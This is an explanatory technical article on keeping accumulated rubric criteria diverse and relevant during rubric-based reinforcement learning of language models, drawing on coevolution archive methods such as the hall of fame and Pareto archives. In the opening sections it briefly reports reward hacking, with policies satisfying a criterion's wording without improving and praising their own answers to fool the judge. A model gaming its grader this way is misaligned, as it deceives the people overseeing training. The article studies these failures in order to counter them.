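# Keeping a Growing Pool of Self-Written Reward Criteria Diverse and Relevant During Training

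## How self-written reward criteria accumulate, and what goes wrong

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as explaining a diagnosis or writing a research report. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In mathematics and programming, a short script can compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running tests. Such a script can't grade an essay, so developers write down what a good response should contain and reward the model for responses that contain it. Each requirement, such as "cites a source for each claim", is a criterion, and the list of criteria for a prompt is a rubric.

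In some systems, a language model periodically reads the current outputs of the model being trained (the policy) and writes new criteria for it. "Self-written" means that the system writes the criteria rather than a person, though the writer is often a separate, stronger model. The criteria accumulate in a pool, and the system needs rules for managing them.

### From a checklist to an update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic scheme. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. Another model, the judge, checks each response against each criterion and returns 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. With k criteria, marks c and weights w, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

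reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

*Rubrics as Rewards* gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Other systems also give faults negative weights and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a response that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. The best version in *Rubrics as Rewards* beat a judge that gave only a score out of ten by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations graded by a language model using rubrics written by physicians. That version showed the judge the whole list of criteria and asked for one overall score; the explicit weighted sum did somewhat worse. But managing a pool requires separate scores, because they record what each criterion does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the score a "training-time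 proxy", and a policy may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without writing better.

To turn rewards into an update, most of these systems use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares the responses to one prompt, the group, with one another. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

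A positive advantage makes the words of a response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The advantage depends only on how the response scores relative to the others in its group, so a group in which every response scores 0.9 gives the policy no more training signal than one in which every response scores 0.1.

This has an odd consequence for criteria that the policy has mastered. For example, three responses might be scored on three criteria. Criterion A requires a source for each claim, B requires the answer in the first paragraph, and C requires a statement of how certain the evidence is.

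| Response | A (weight 2) | B (weight 1) | C (weight 1) | Reward with A | Reward without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With A in the rubric, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.204. Without A, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.408. The advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both cases.

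Criterion A is saturated, which *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as every response in the group receiving full credit. It adds the same amount to each reward, so subtracting the mean removes it. Its weight stays in the denominator of the reward, where it shrinks the gaps between responses and the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels that effect too. *RuACT* (2026) gives the same derivation and adds that no reweighting can restore such a criterion's effect. The cancellation is exact except for a tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. In that variant, dropping A would double the advantages in the example without changing their direction.

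So under standard GRPO, dropping a saturated criterion such as A doesn't change the current update. A can be identified as saturated only after the judge has scored it, so judging takes less compute only from the next visit to the prompt onwards, when the judge has one fewer criterion to check in each response.

By then, however, the policy has changed. Suppose that response 1 now meets A and B, response 2 meets A and C, and response 3 meets B and C but cites nothing. With A still in the rubric, the rewards are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, and the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. If the system has dropped A, the rewards are 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00, and the advantages flip sign to −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so training pushes the policy towards the response without sources. A had no effect on the advantages while the policy reliably cited sources, but keeping it would have prevented this reversal.

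Saturation is common. *RuACT* logged 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. Every response met the criterion in 35.69% of the pairs, and every response failed it in another 25.19%. The combined share stayed near 60% at each checkpoint.

A criterion that every response fails cancels in the same way, but it may point to a real unmet requirement, so Tian and colleagues leave such criteria in place. The probes in *RuACT* support this choice by showing that the model could meet a criterion it almost always failed. It met the criterion 1.13% of the time before the experimenters wrote it into the prompt, and 91.25% of the time afterward.

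Responses that saturate a criterion may still differ in quality. A second judge with a finer scale found differences in 71% of the saturated cases that the yes-or-no mark had hidden. When a group ties on all the criteria together, it is nearly always because the model has mastered them. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), every response scored 0.8 or above in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or below in only 2.2%.

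### Why systems keep writing new criteria

One remedy for saturation is to use more demanding criteria. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that coarse criteria leave strong models with nothing to learn from, so they had language models write more demanding rubrics before training, with more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing. This only delays saturation, since Tian and colleagues observed that more and more of their initial criteria saturated as their runs went on.

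A list written in advance also cannot cover faults that nobody has seen yet. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide, with one criterion, that the response mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that mentions this gets full credit, whether it stops there or digresses into the solubility of calcium carbonate. The paper also cites earlier work in which policies trained with rubrics praised their own answers ("The following advice is the most relevant"), which often fooled the judge. A criterion against self-praise is easy to write, but few people would think of it before seeing the habit.

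The method therefore compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier or reference version, and asks a language model to turn the differences into criteria. It makes eight comparisons per prompt and ends up with about eight new criteria. Training with these criteria beat training on the fixed lists by up to 8% across several benchmarks.

Rezaei and colleagues also offer a formal argument. They assume that the true quality of a response is a weighted sum over a full set of criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. The gap between the ideal update and the actual one is then at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria, so each true criterion the system adds tightens the bound. But they also assume that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true set. An irrelevant criterion adds its own error, which the bound leaves out, and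 a language model that writes eight criteria per visit will write some irrelevant ones.

Keeping the old list of criteria can do harm. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used criteria to guide edits to the software around a language model, without changing the model's weights. With criteria frozen at their initial state, the system averaged 44.4 on unseen tasks, slightly below the 45.8 it reached with no criteria. With evolving criteria, it reached 53.7. The same may not hold when criteria feed a reward directly.

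*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a broader argument that for any finite fixed set of criteria, some true reward function exists that the set fails to predict at all. This argument is limited because a changing pool is also finite at every moment, and the theorem does not establish how likely such a failure is. The survey's practical warning is more important. Once the criteria change during training, a rising score may reflect easier criteria, and checkpoints become difficult to compare.

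### Four ways a pool goes wrong

If a system adds criteria and never removes any, its pool grows without limit. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) point this out in *DR Tulu*, a system that keeps some starting criteria permanently and ranks the rest by how widely they spread the scores. Without such limits, they note, the number of criteria would "grow linearly". The judge's work grows too. If it judges each criterion separately, 16 responses and 30 criteria already require 480 judgements for one prompt at one step. A larger pool can also hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues used their whole ranked pool instead of the ten best criteria, the average on unseen tasks fell from 53.7 to 49.0. Saturated criteria would not cause such a loss in a GRPO reward, because they cancel out. The danger is that many minor criteria still separate responses and together outweigh the few that matter.

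Pools also fill with near-duplicates. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls criteria redundant when they reward or penalize the same behaviour several times, and proposes testing for this by removing one and checking whether anything changes besides the allocation of points. Three phrasings of "be concise", each with weight 1, unintentionally give concision a weight of 3. Duplicates also make it less effective to drop criteria at random, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does during training so that the policy cannot fit itself too closely to any of them. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, a requirement with three copies disappears completely only one time in eight. The method therefore groups criteria with similar meanings and drops each group together.

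*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has several language-model roles write criteria separately, and it removes only exact duplicates rather than merging similar criteria. It argues that agreement between roles can signal importance, and that a model asked to merge criteria introduces its own biases. This argument has some force when the roles work independently, but much less when one model extends the pool step after step, because five versions of a criterion may then show only that the model tends to use a particular phrase.

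Clearing out the pool leads to the opposite failure, the loss of checks that still matter. The flipped signs in the example above show how this happens. *HarnessRL* (2026) includes the log of a run where something similar seems to have happened. Two criteria on coupling chemistry entered the rubric at step 30, and the system had to restore both at step 260. It is less clear how often a policy stops meeting a requirement after its criterion is dropped. Tian and colleagues routinely replaced saturated criteria in their experiments, and later versions of the policy still largely satisfied the old ones. A learned behavior may persist after its reward is removed, at least for the length of a run. The system can detect a lapse only if it keeps some record of what it removed. *AMARIS* (2026) makes this point about updates in general, arguing that an updater without a memory cannot determine whether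 a fault has appeared before or whether an earlier fix for it failed.

The last failure is lock-in, where an odd early criterion survives because the rules favour whatever is already in the pool. An ordinary duplicate filter can cause this. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) has a language model compare each new criterion with the existing ones and flag it if the two share an intent, if one is a special case of the other, or if the existing one covers at least 70% of the new one's meaning. This is a reasonable test of overlap, but in a growing pool, a rule that always rejects the new criterion would also reject a more precise version of a clumsy existing one.

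Lock-in can get worse when the system scores new criteria by their agreement with what it has stored. *SERPO* (2026) rates a criterion partly by whether it ranks a stored set of good, normal and bad responses in the stored order. If that order is wrong, a criterion that would correct it gets a low rating for doing so. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of updating the rubric and the policy together, but doesn't measure them. Breaking the loop requires a measure of success from outside the pool, such as a correct answer or a human judgement.

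### What an archive has to decide

Preventing one of these failures can make another more likely. Strict pruning keeps a pool small and free of repeats, but it can also remove useful checks. Protecting old criteria prevents that loss but increases the risk of lock-in. Researchers in evolutionary computation, where programs improve candidate solutions by variation and selection, faced the same tradeoff long before rubrics existed. They responded by keeping archives of past opponents, tests or solutions, with rules for what enters and what leaves. Archives differ widely in their details, but each design involves four decisions.

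The first is admission. A system may accept every new criterion, or it may accept one only if it scores some responses higher than others, detects a failure that no other criterion detects, or agrees with an outside reference.

Next, the system selects the active set, the criteria that count towards the reward at a given step. This set can be much smaller than the pool, because storing a criterion costs almost nothing but judging with it costs money at every step.

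Many systems do not distinguish between retiring a criterion, which deletes it permanently, and leaving it out of the current active set, which keeps it in storage for possible reuse. The retirement rule can also vary within the pool. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* suggests using permanent criteria for broad dimensions such as factuality and safety, and changing detailed checklist items as the model's ability changes.

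Finally, the measure of diversity determines which criteria the other rules treat as new or redundant. Comparing the text of criteria takes little compute but is unreliable. "Valid JSON" and "has the required keys" look similar but test different things, while two criteria that share no words may flag exactly the same responses. Comparing the scores that criteria give to actual responses detects this second problem, but the result depends on which responses the policy happened to generate. A third option is to measure coverage, the share of known failures that at least one active criterion catches. This is closest to what a developer cares about, but it requires a list of failures from outside the pool.

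## The hall of fame: testing against past champions

In competitive coevolution, a form of evolutionary computation, two populations of programs, such as predators and prey or the two sides of a board game, improve by competing with each other. A program's fitness, the score that determines whether it leaves offspring, depends on how well it does against the other population, which keeps changing. A policy trained on self-written criteria is in a similar position, because the criteria change in response to its behaviour.

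### How progress turns into a cycle

Ideally the two populations enter an arms race, in which each improvement on one side forces an improvement on the other. But a program can learn to beat its current opponents and lose the ability to beat earlier ones. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, if the first population plays rock, the second does best to switch to paper. The first then does best to switch to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, and the second to scissors, which makes rock the first population's best choice again. Every switch wins against the current opponent, but neither side has become better at the game.

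Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, found the same kind of cycle with four strategies. They evolved neural networks that steered two simulated robots, a predator with a camera and a prey that could move twice as fast. The predators alternated between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come near, while the prey alternated between racing around and sitting still by a wall. A prey can escape a chasing predator by racing around, but a waiting predator catches the racing prey. Sitting still then protects the prey from a predator that waits, but not from one that chases.

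In these runs, each robot already competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. In the best run, the prey adopted fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later and rediscovered it in generation 58. For about ten generations before the rediscovery, the stored opponents would have included no fast-moving prey, so selection would not have favored predators that could still catch them.

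### Keeping the champions

Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, proposed saving the best individual from every generation in an archive called the hall of fame and testing new individuals against these past champions. Evolutionary algorithms often copy their best individuals into the next generation so that they can reproduce, but the hall of fame keeps them only for testing.

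If every new individual played every stored champion, each evaluation would require more games as the run went on. Having each individual play only a sample of champions, alongside current opponents, keeps the number of games fixed. *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network* (Lubberts and Miikkulainen, 2001) reports that Rosin also tried choosing this sample for variety, and that a random sample worked just as well.

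Nolfi and Floreano tested the idea by changing only how they chose each robot's ten opponents, drawing them at random from all previous generations instead of from the last ten. The robots used the same kinds of strategies as before, but switched between them less abruptly, so evolution had time to refine them. By the end, the best robots did almost perfectly against the champions of their own run.

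That measure favours the hall of fame, which trains robots against those same champions. When Nolfi and Floreano matched the robots against opponents from runs without a hall of fame, the hall-of-fame robots still tended to be better, but by less than one would expect from their earlier scores. In a further experiment, they gave the prey a camera too. Ordinary coevolution now made steady progress, because the prey could improve a strategy instead of abandoning it. The hall of fame again produced higher scores within its own runs, but in direct contests the robots from ordinary runs tended to win. Results varied widely between runs, so this is weak evidence that the hall of fame does harm. It does show that scores against an archive can overstate how well robots do against other opponents. Similarly, a policy could improve on every old and new criterion in its pool and still write worse answers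 than a policy trained another way.

Nolfi and Floreano also object to the hall of fame in principle. As the archive grows, old opponents make up more of the sample, so there is less pressure to beat the current ones. If ten opponents are drawn at random, about five come from the latest ten generations at generation 20, but only about one does at generation 100. Coevolution is useful because the opponents keep changing, and a growing archive gradually makes the set of opponents nearly fixed.

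Reserving places for current opponents limits this effect. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, evolved robots that fought duels, and tested each one against four current champions and eight random members of the hall of fame, so current opponents always made up a third of the sample. A criterion pool could likewise reserve some places in the active set for recent criteria and fill the rest from storage.

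### Rewarding rare wins

The hall of fame was one of three methods that Rosin and Belew tested on the games of Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Another, competitive fitness sharing, changes how much a win is worth. As Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, explains, each opponent is worth a fixed number of points, which the players that defeat it share. If the opponent is worth one point, then:

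fitness of player i = sum of 1/Nⱼ over every opponent j that i beats

where Nⱼ is the number of players that beat opponent j. For example, four players might face four opponents, with these results:

| Player | Opponents beaten | Wins | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.17 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.17 |
| C | 1, 2 | 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

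D ranks last when we count wins, so evolution would probably eliminate it. Sharing ranks D ahead of C because only D beats opponent 4. This gives later generations a chance to inherit that skill.

This applies to a pool if we treat criteria as the players and known failures as the opponents, so that a criterion "beats" a failure by catching it. Three phrasings of "be concise" that catch the same failures would then split the credit instead of each getting all of it. A criterion that catches a failure the others miss would keep all the credit for it, even if the criterion rarely applies. But the failures must be real, because if the system counted every flagged response as a failure, a criterion that flagged good responses at random could get full credit for the ones no other criterion flagged.

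The remaining method, shared sampling, chooses a varied set of opponents when there is no time to play them all. It starts with the individual that beat the most opponents in the previous generation, then adds one that did well where the first did badly, and so on until the sample is large enough. Suppose that A to D now serve as test opponents for the other population, with room for only two. A and B have the most wins, but they have the same strengths. Shared sampling picks A and then D, which together beat all four of their own opponents. The same method could choose the active set of criteria. If A to D were criteria and their opponents were known failures, A and B would catch three of the four failures, while A and D would catch all four with the same amount of judging.

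Lubberts and Miikkulainen measured what each method contributed by evolving neural networks to play Go on a small board. With all three methods, the networks took an average of 7 generations to beat GNU Go, an existing program. They took 12 generations without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. The hall of fame made the smallest difference in this test, but that doesn't show it is the least useful method in general. Its purpose is to prevent forgetting over a long run, whereas the test measured how quickly the networks could beat one fixed program, and after seven generations the hall of fame holds only a handful of champions.

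Another result from these experiments is relevant to fixed lists of criteria. Networks trained only against GNU Go took 18 generations to beat it, then nearly stopped improving. The coevolved networks kept improving, and from about their seventh generation they beat all the networks trained against GNU Go.

### What happens in longer runs

In later experiments, researchers distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. They can only estimate global progress, usually by testing against opponents from separate runs or later generations.

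Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, ran predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, with five runs per method. In the control method, all 80 robots on one side played all 80 on the other. This method produced neither historical nor global progress, so playing many current opponents did not make up for having no safeguard against forgetting.

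The generalist algorithm trains ten robots against ten opponents at a time and holds back the other 70. After 100 generations, it tests the trained robots against all 80 opponents and discards those that improved against the ten but got worse against the rest. With this filter, predators made measurable global progress until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000. The algorithm prevents forgetting without keeping any past champions, because it rejects narrow improvements before they spread.

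Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared a version of this algorithm against three types of archive. They ran each method ten times, for 75 billion simulation steps per run, then matched the best predator and prey from each run against the best opponents from all 40 runs. A predator scores higher the sooner it catches the prey, and the prey receives 1 minus the predator's score.

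| Method | How it chooses opponents | Predator score | Prey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | At random from all past champions, as in the hall of fame | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | At random from up to 25,000 champions, after removing those that others outperform throughout | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | At random from the past champions of ten separate populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Ten current opponents for training, all 80 for selection | 0.572 | 0.720 |

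All four methods made progress in the long run, but only the generalist algorithm improved in every phase. The plain hall of fame had the lowest scores. Removing weaker champions did not improve on it significantly, and the pruned archive worked best when it was still large. Filling the archive from ten populations helped significantly. By analogy, a pool of reward criteria may gain more from having several independent writers than from carefully pruning one writer's criteria.

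Another check, modeled on the generalist algorithm, would need no archive. A system could leave some criteria out of the reward and reject a new version of the policy if it improved on the rewarded criteria but got worse on the others. This check would be weaker than an outside anchor, because held-back criteria from the same writer would share that writer's blind spots. The robot evidence also covers only one kind of contest, and Nolfi helped develop the method that won.

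### Measuring progress with a dominance tournament

Comparing every champion with every other takes a lot of computation, and counting wins can mislead. Stanley and Miikkulainen give the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498, including the first. They propose the dominance tournament instead. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy. A later champion becomes dominant only if it beats every earlier dominant strategy by winning more of the 288 games they play against each other from varied starting positions.

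In rock, paper, scissors, rock might be the first dominant strategy. Paper beats it and becomes the second. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it doesn't qualify, and the count stays at two however long the players keep switching. In the robot duels, 13 runs of the full method, each lasting 500 generations, reached 11 to 19 levels, averaging 15.15. Comparing every pair of a run's 500 champions would take about 125,000 comparisons. A dominance tournament with 15 levels needs fewer than 8,000, because a challenger faces only the earlier dominant strategies and drops out at its first loss.

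A dominance tournament could help compare checkpoints whose criteria have changed. People, or a judge that stays the same throughout, could compare a new checkpoint's answers with those of each earlier dominant checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts. The new checkpoint would count as progress only if it won every comparison. The tournament still uses only competitors from a single run, so it can rule out cycling among them but can't establish global progress. It also gives little evidence about which archive rule caused the progress, since Stanley and Miikkulainen used the hall of fame throughout.

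### Drawing from a large archive

With random sampling, many games are against champions that the current players beat easily. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, was trained with a preference for past players that could still beat the current one. One of its rules weights each past player by (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the current player's win rate against it and p sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. With p = 2 and win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the three past players receive about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games.

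Under this rule, a past player with a recorded win rate of 1 gets no games. If the record changes only when the two play each other, the system will never notice that the current player has forgotten how to win. Prioritized Level Replay, a 2021 method that chooses which game levels an agent should practise, addresses a similar problem by adding a staleness term:

chance of drawing an item = (1 − ρ) × (share based on its score) + ρ × (share based on staleness)

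The score estimates how much the agent can still learn from a level. The staleness share is proportional to the time since the agent last played the level, and ρ sets the balance between the two. If the agent last played three levels 1, 10 and 89 turns ago, and ρ is 0.1, the third has at least an 8.9% chance of selection, however low its score.

In a criterion pool, the counterpart of a past champion is a criterion that used to be useful, such as a requirement to cite sources after the policy has learned to cite them. Suppose a pool holds 200 criteria that apply to every prompt, and the active set consists of 8 current criteria and 4 drawn from the other 192. Judging 16 responses on these 12 criteria takes 192 judgements instead of 3,200, and the system doesn't delete any criteria. The 4 drawn criteria must be the same for all responses in a group, because otherwise the rewards would not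 be comparable.

The drawback is that checks become rarer as the pool grows. With random draws, a stored criterion is checked once every 48 groups on average, with a 12% chance of going unchecked for 100 groups. Doubling the number of stored criteria doubles the average wait. Drawing the four that have waited longest would check each one exactly every 48 groups. If a check shows that the policy no longer meets an old criterion, the system can return that criterion to regular use, which is the idea behind dormant criteria.

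AlphaStar's preference for hard opponents transfers less well to criteria. Every response fails the hardest criteria, so under GRPO they contribute nothing to the update, and some may be impossible to meet. A better weight for a yes-or-no criterion is q(1 − q), where q is the share of responses that meet it. This is the variance of the marks, which is highest when half the responses pass and zero when all pass or all fail. A mastered criterion therefore gets no weight, so the staleness term is still necessary.

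### Where criteria differ from opponents

The robots forgot partly because their strategies were incompatible, since a predator can't chase and wait at the same time. Many criteria are compatible. For example, a response can cite its sources and also state how certain the evidence is. This may be why Tian and colleagues found that later policies still largely satisfied criteria that had been dropped from the rubric. Cycling is more likely when criteria pull in opposite directions. A writer that sees long answers may add "be concise", then replace it with "cover the exceptions" when the answers become thin. Keeping both criteria would force the policy to balance them, much as the hall of fame forces a robot to handle both kinds of opponent.

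A past champion can also play any later opponent, but many criteria apply to only one prompt. For example, a requirement to mention limewater can only test answers about carbon dioxide. If training returns to that prompt only a few times, the stored criterion has few chances to detect forgetting, no matter how criteria are sampled.

The most serious difference between past champions and stored criteria is that a criterion can be irrelevant to quality. Beating a past champion is always a success at the game, because the rules define success, even if the champion is weak or so similar to the others that training becomes too narrow. A criterion such as "uses at least three headings" may separate responses well for a while and then enter storage as formerly useful. Sampling would bring it back throughout the run and reward the policy for adding headings each time. Before storing a criterion,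 a system therefore needs outside evidence that it is relevant, for instance that people preferred the responses that met it.

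## Pareto archives: keeping the tests that tell solutions apart

Test opponents enter the hall of fame based on how well they played. De Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (2004), objects that this ignores how informative they are as tests. A champion that beats every current player doesn't show which of them is best. Other coevolutionary methods therefore keep candidate solutions and tests in separate populations, and select tests for what they reveal about the solutions.

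This framing fits reward criteria better than a contest between players does, because a criterion is a test, and a solution can be a single response or a version of the policy. The typical failures also match. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes "disengagement", in which opponents are either too weak to give any reason to adapt or so strong that progress is impossible. The first case corresponds to a saturated criterion, and the second to a criterion that every response fails.

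### Distinctions, dominance and goals

A test makes a distinction between two solutions if it gives one a higher score than the other. With pass-or-fail tests, this means one passes and the other fails. If p out of n responses meet a criterion, it makes p × (n − p) distinctions. In a group of 16, a criterion that 8 responses meet makes 64 distinctions, one that 15 meet makes 15, and a saturated criterion makes none. Dividing by n² gives q(1 − q), the variance of the marks, where q = p/n. But two criteria with the same variance may separate different pairs of responses.

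Suppose that three answers to a question get these marks:

| Answer | Cites sources | Answers first | States certainty | Under 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One solution Pareto-dominates another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. X dominates Y, but neither X nor Z dominates the other, because each passes a test that the other fails.

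Which answers a search should keep depends on the solution concept, the rule that defines what counts as the goal. If the goal is the best average result, also called maximum expected utility, the search should keep X. If the goal is the Pareto set, which contains every solution that no other dominates, it should keep both X and Z. The goal can also be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Here one side chooses an answer, the other chooses a test, and both may choose at random. Picking X half the time and Z half the time passes any test with a probability of at least 50%, and no other mix of these answers guarantees more.

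A rubric reward is a weighted average of criteria, and standard training maximizes that average, so duplicating a criterion adds to its weight. Under Pareto dominance, duplicating a test doesn't change which solutions dominate others, because any solution that passes the original also passes the copy.

A small set of tests can also preserve every dominance relation that a larger set reveals, as long as it makes all the same distinctions. De Jong and Pollack's *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* uses this to show that coevolution can in principle evaluate solutions perfectly. In the table, "answers first" separates only pairs that "cites sources" also separates, so removing it leaves every dominance relation intact. The averages do change, and Y and Z are now tied. The criterion is redundant only for these three answers, and a fourth that cites sources but buries its conclusion would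 make it necessary again.

### The incremental archive, step by step

De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, or IPCA, stores solutions and tests separately. A program called the generator supplies new ones, usually by varying existing ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The archive drops any stored solution that another stored solution dominates.
2. The generator produces new solutions and new tests.
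3. A new test enters if it helps to show that a new solution is useful, meaning that no stored solution dominates it or has identical results. A test also enters if it defeats a new solution that passes every stored test.
4. Each new solution that is useful on the enlarged set of tests enters.

The archive never removes tests. Suppose it holds answer A and the test "cites sources", which A passes. Answer B also cites sources, so it gets the same result as A and would not enter. But if the generator also supplies the test "under 200 words", which B passes and A fails, both B and the new test enter. B now dominates A, so the archive drops A at the start of the next round. It keeps both tests, even though B, the only answer left, passes both.

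De Jong shows why an archive must keep easier tests that still tell solutions apart. Suppose a solution passes test 1 but fails the harder test 2, and the archive discards test 1 as too easy. A new solution then passes test 2 but fails test 1. Judged on test 2 alone, the new solution appears to dominate the old one and replaces it, so the archive no longer has a solution that passes test 1. Dropping a saturated criterion carries the same risk.

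IPCA guarantees monotonic progress, which de Jong defines by two conditions. First, if one stored solution passes every test in some set, then at every later time at least one stored solution must pass that whole set. Second, after each change to the solution archive, a stored solution must pass some set of tests that no single stored solution could pass before.

The proof follows from the rules. A solution leaves only if another dominates it, and the dominating solution passes every test the first one passed. Tests never leave, so later comparisons still include them and no ability is lost. A new solution enters only if it passes a set of tests that no single stored solution passes in full.

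The guarantee applies to the archive as a whole, so one solution may cite sources while another is concise, and no single solution has to do both. GRPO training, by contrast, updates one policy. An archive of checkpoints could meet de Jong's definition even if the latest checkpoint no longer cited sources, as long as an older one did.

The guarantee also assumes that tests are pass-or-fail and always give the same solution the same mark, and that the archive has room for every test it admits. The generator must sometimes produce an improvement, because an archive can only prevent losses. If there are finitely many possible solutions and tests, and the generator has some chance of producing each of them, the archive eventually reaches the Pareto set for all possible tests. This may take too long to be useful, and Yo and de Jong (2007) note in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*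 that there is no known bound on the time required.

De Jong tested IPCA on an artificial game called Compare-on-One, in which each solution and each test is a list of three numbers. A test checks only the position of its highest number, and a solution passes if its number in that position is at least as high. For example, the test (2, 5, 1) checks only the second position, so the solution (9, 4, 9) fails. If all the tests come to check the same position, the other two numbers can decline unnoticed. De Jong therefore measured progress by a solution's lowest number, and made random changes more likely to lower a number than to raise it. A harder version rounded every number down to a multiple of 0.25, which hid small improvements.

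Averaged over 50 runs, IPCA made steady progress on both versions, while the same generator without the archive quickly got worse. Another algorithm, which accepts a new individual only if it dominates an existing one, was faster on the smooth version but failed on the rounded one because it could not keep the intermediate steps that lead to an improvement. De Jong argues that the dominance tournament can stall for a similar reason if it is used to choose what to store, since solutions with different tradeoffs do not dominate one another. With IPCA's more open rule, the test archive kept growing throughout the runs.

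### Making the archive finite

The Layered Pareto-Coevolution Archive (LAPCA) limits its growth by storing solutions in a chosen number of layers. The first layer contains the solutions that no other solution dominates. The second contains those that no other solution dominates once the first layer is removed, and each later layer follows the same rule. The archive keeps only the tests needed to separate solutions in the same layer or in neighbouring layers.

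This gives up the guarantee, and de Jong proved that no number of layers restores it. Suppose every stored version of a policy cites its sources. The citation criterion no longer distinguishes any two of them, so it leaves the archive. Newer versions could then stop citing sources while improving in other ways, and eventually replace all the versions that still did. More layers delay this loss, because more new versions must arrive before the old ones leave, but they can't rule it out.

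The layers suggest a simple safeguard for reward criteria. As long as one stored answer lacks sources, the citation criterion still separates it from the others and is kept. By analogy, a system could check criteria for redundancy against a fixed set of old responses, including poor ones, rather than only against the current group. A criterion that is saturated on the current group would still separate the old responses.

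Evidence on LAPCA is mixed. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, de Jong reports that it made sustained progress on the rounded game with small, stable archives. *Coevolution Of Neural Networks Using A Layered Pareto Archive* compared it with the hall of fame on the video game Pong, and found that the players were equally good but that LAPCA needed significantly less space. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, got worse results when they ran Compare-on-One with two, three and five numbers per solution. They gave each method a million evaluations and averaged ten runs. A method with a larger archive must spend more evaluations on each generation, so it completes fewer of them:

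| Numbers per solution | IPCA | LAPCA, 3 layers | LAPCA, 10 layers | Coordinate System Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 408 | 915 | 488 | 981 |
| 3 | 344 | 381 | 51 | 928 |
| 5 | 345 | 105 | 41 | 706 |

With two numbers, LAPCA beat IPCA. With three, IPCA beat every version of LAPCA, and with five, neither made substantial progress on the lowest number. Jaśkowski and Krawiec suspect that LAPCA's layers filled up with solutions that did not dominate one another. The result surprised them because earlier work had found LAPCA better on a similar problem. They suggest that a difference in how they generated new solutions may explain the conflict.

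Their own method, the Coordinate System Archive, did best. It looks for tests that examine the same skill at different levels of difficulty. For instance, "cites a source for each claim" is a harder version of "cites at least one source", because any answer that makes a claim and meets the first criterion also meets the second. The archive tries to keep one test for each such skill, then repeatedly adds the test that separates the most pairs of stored solutions still tied. This greedy rule could also select an active set of criteria. So far the support for it comes from its developers' experiments on one artificial game.

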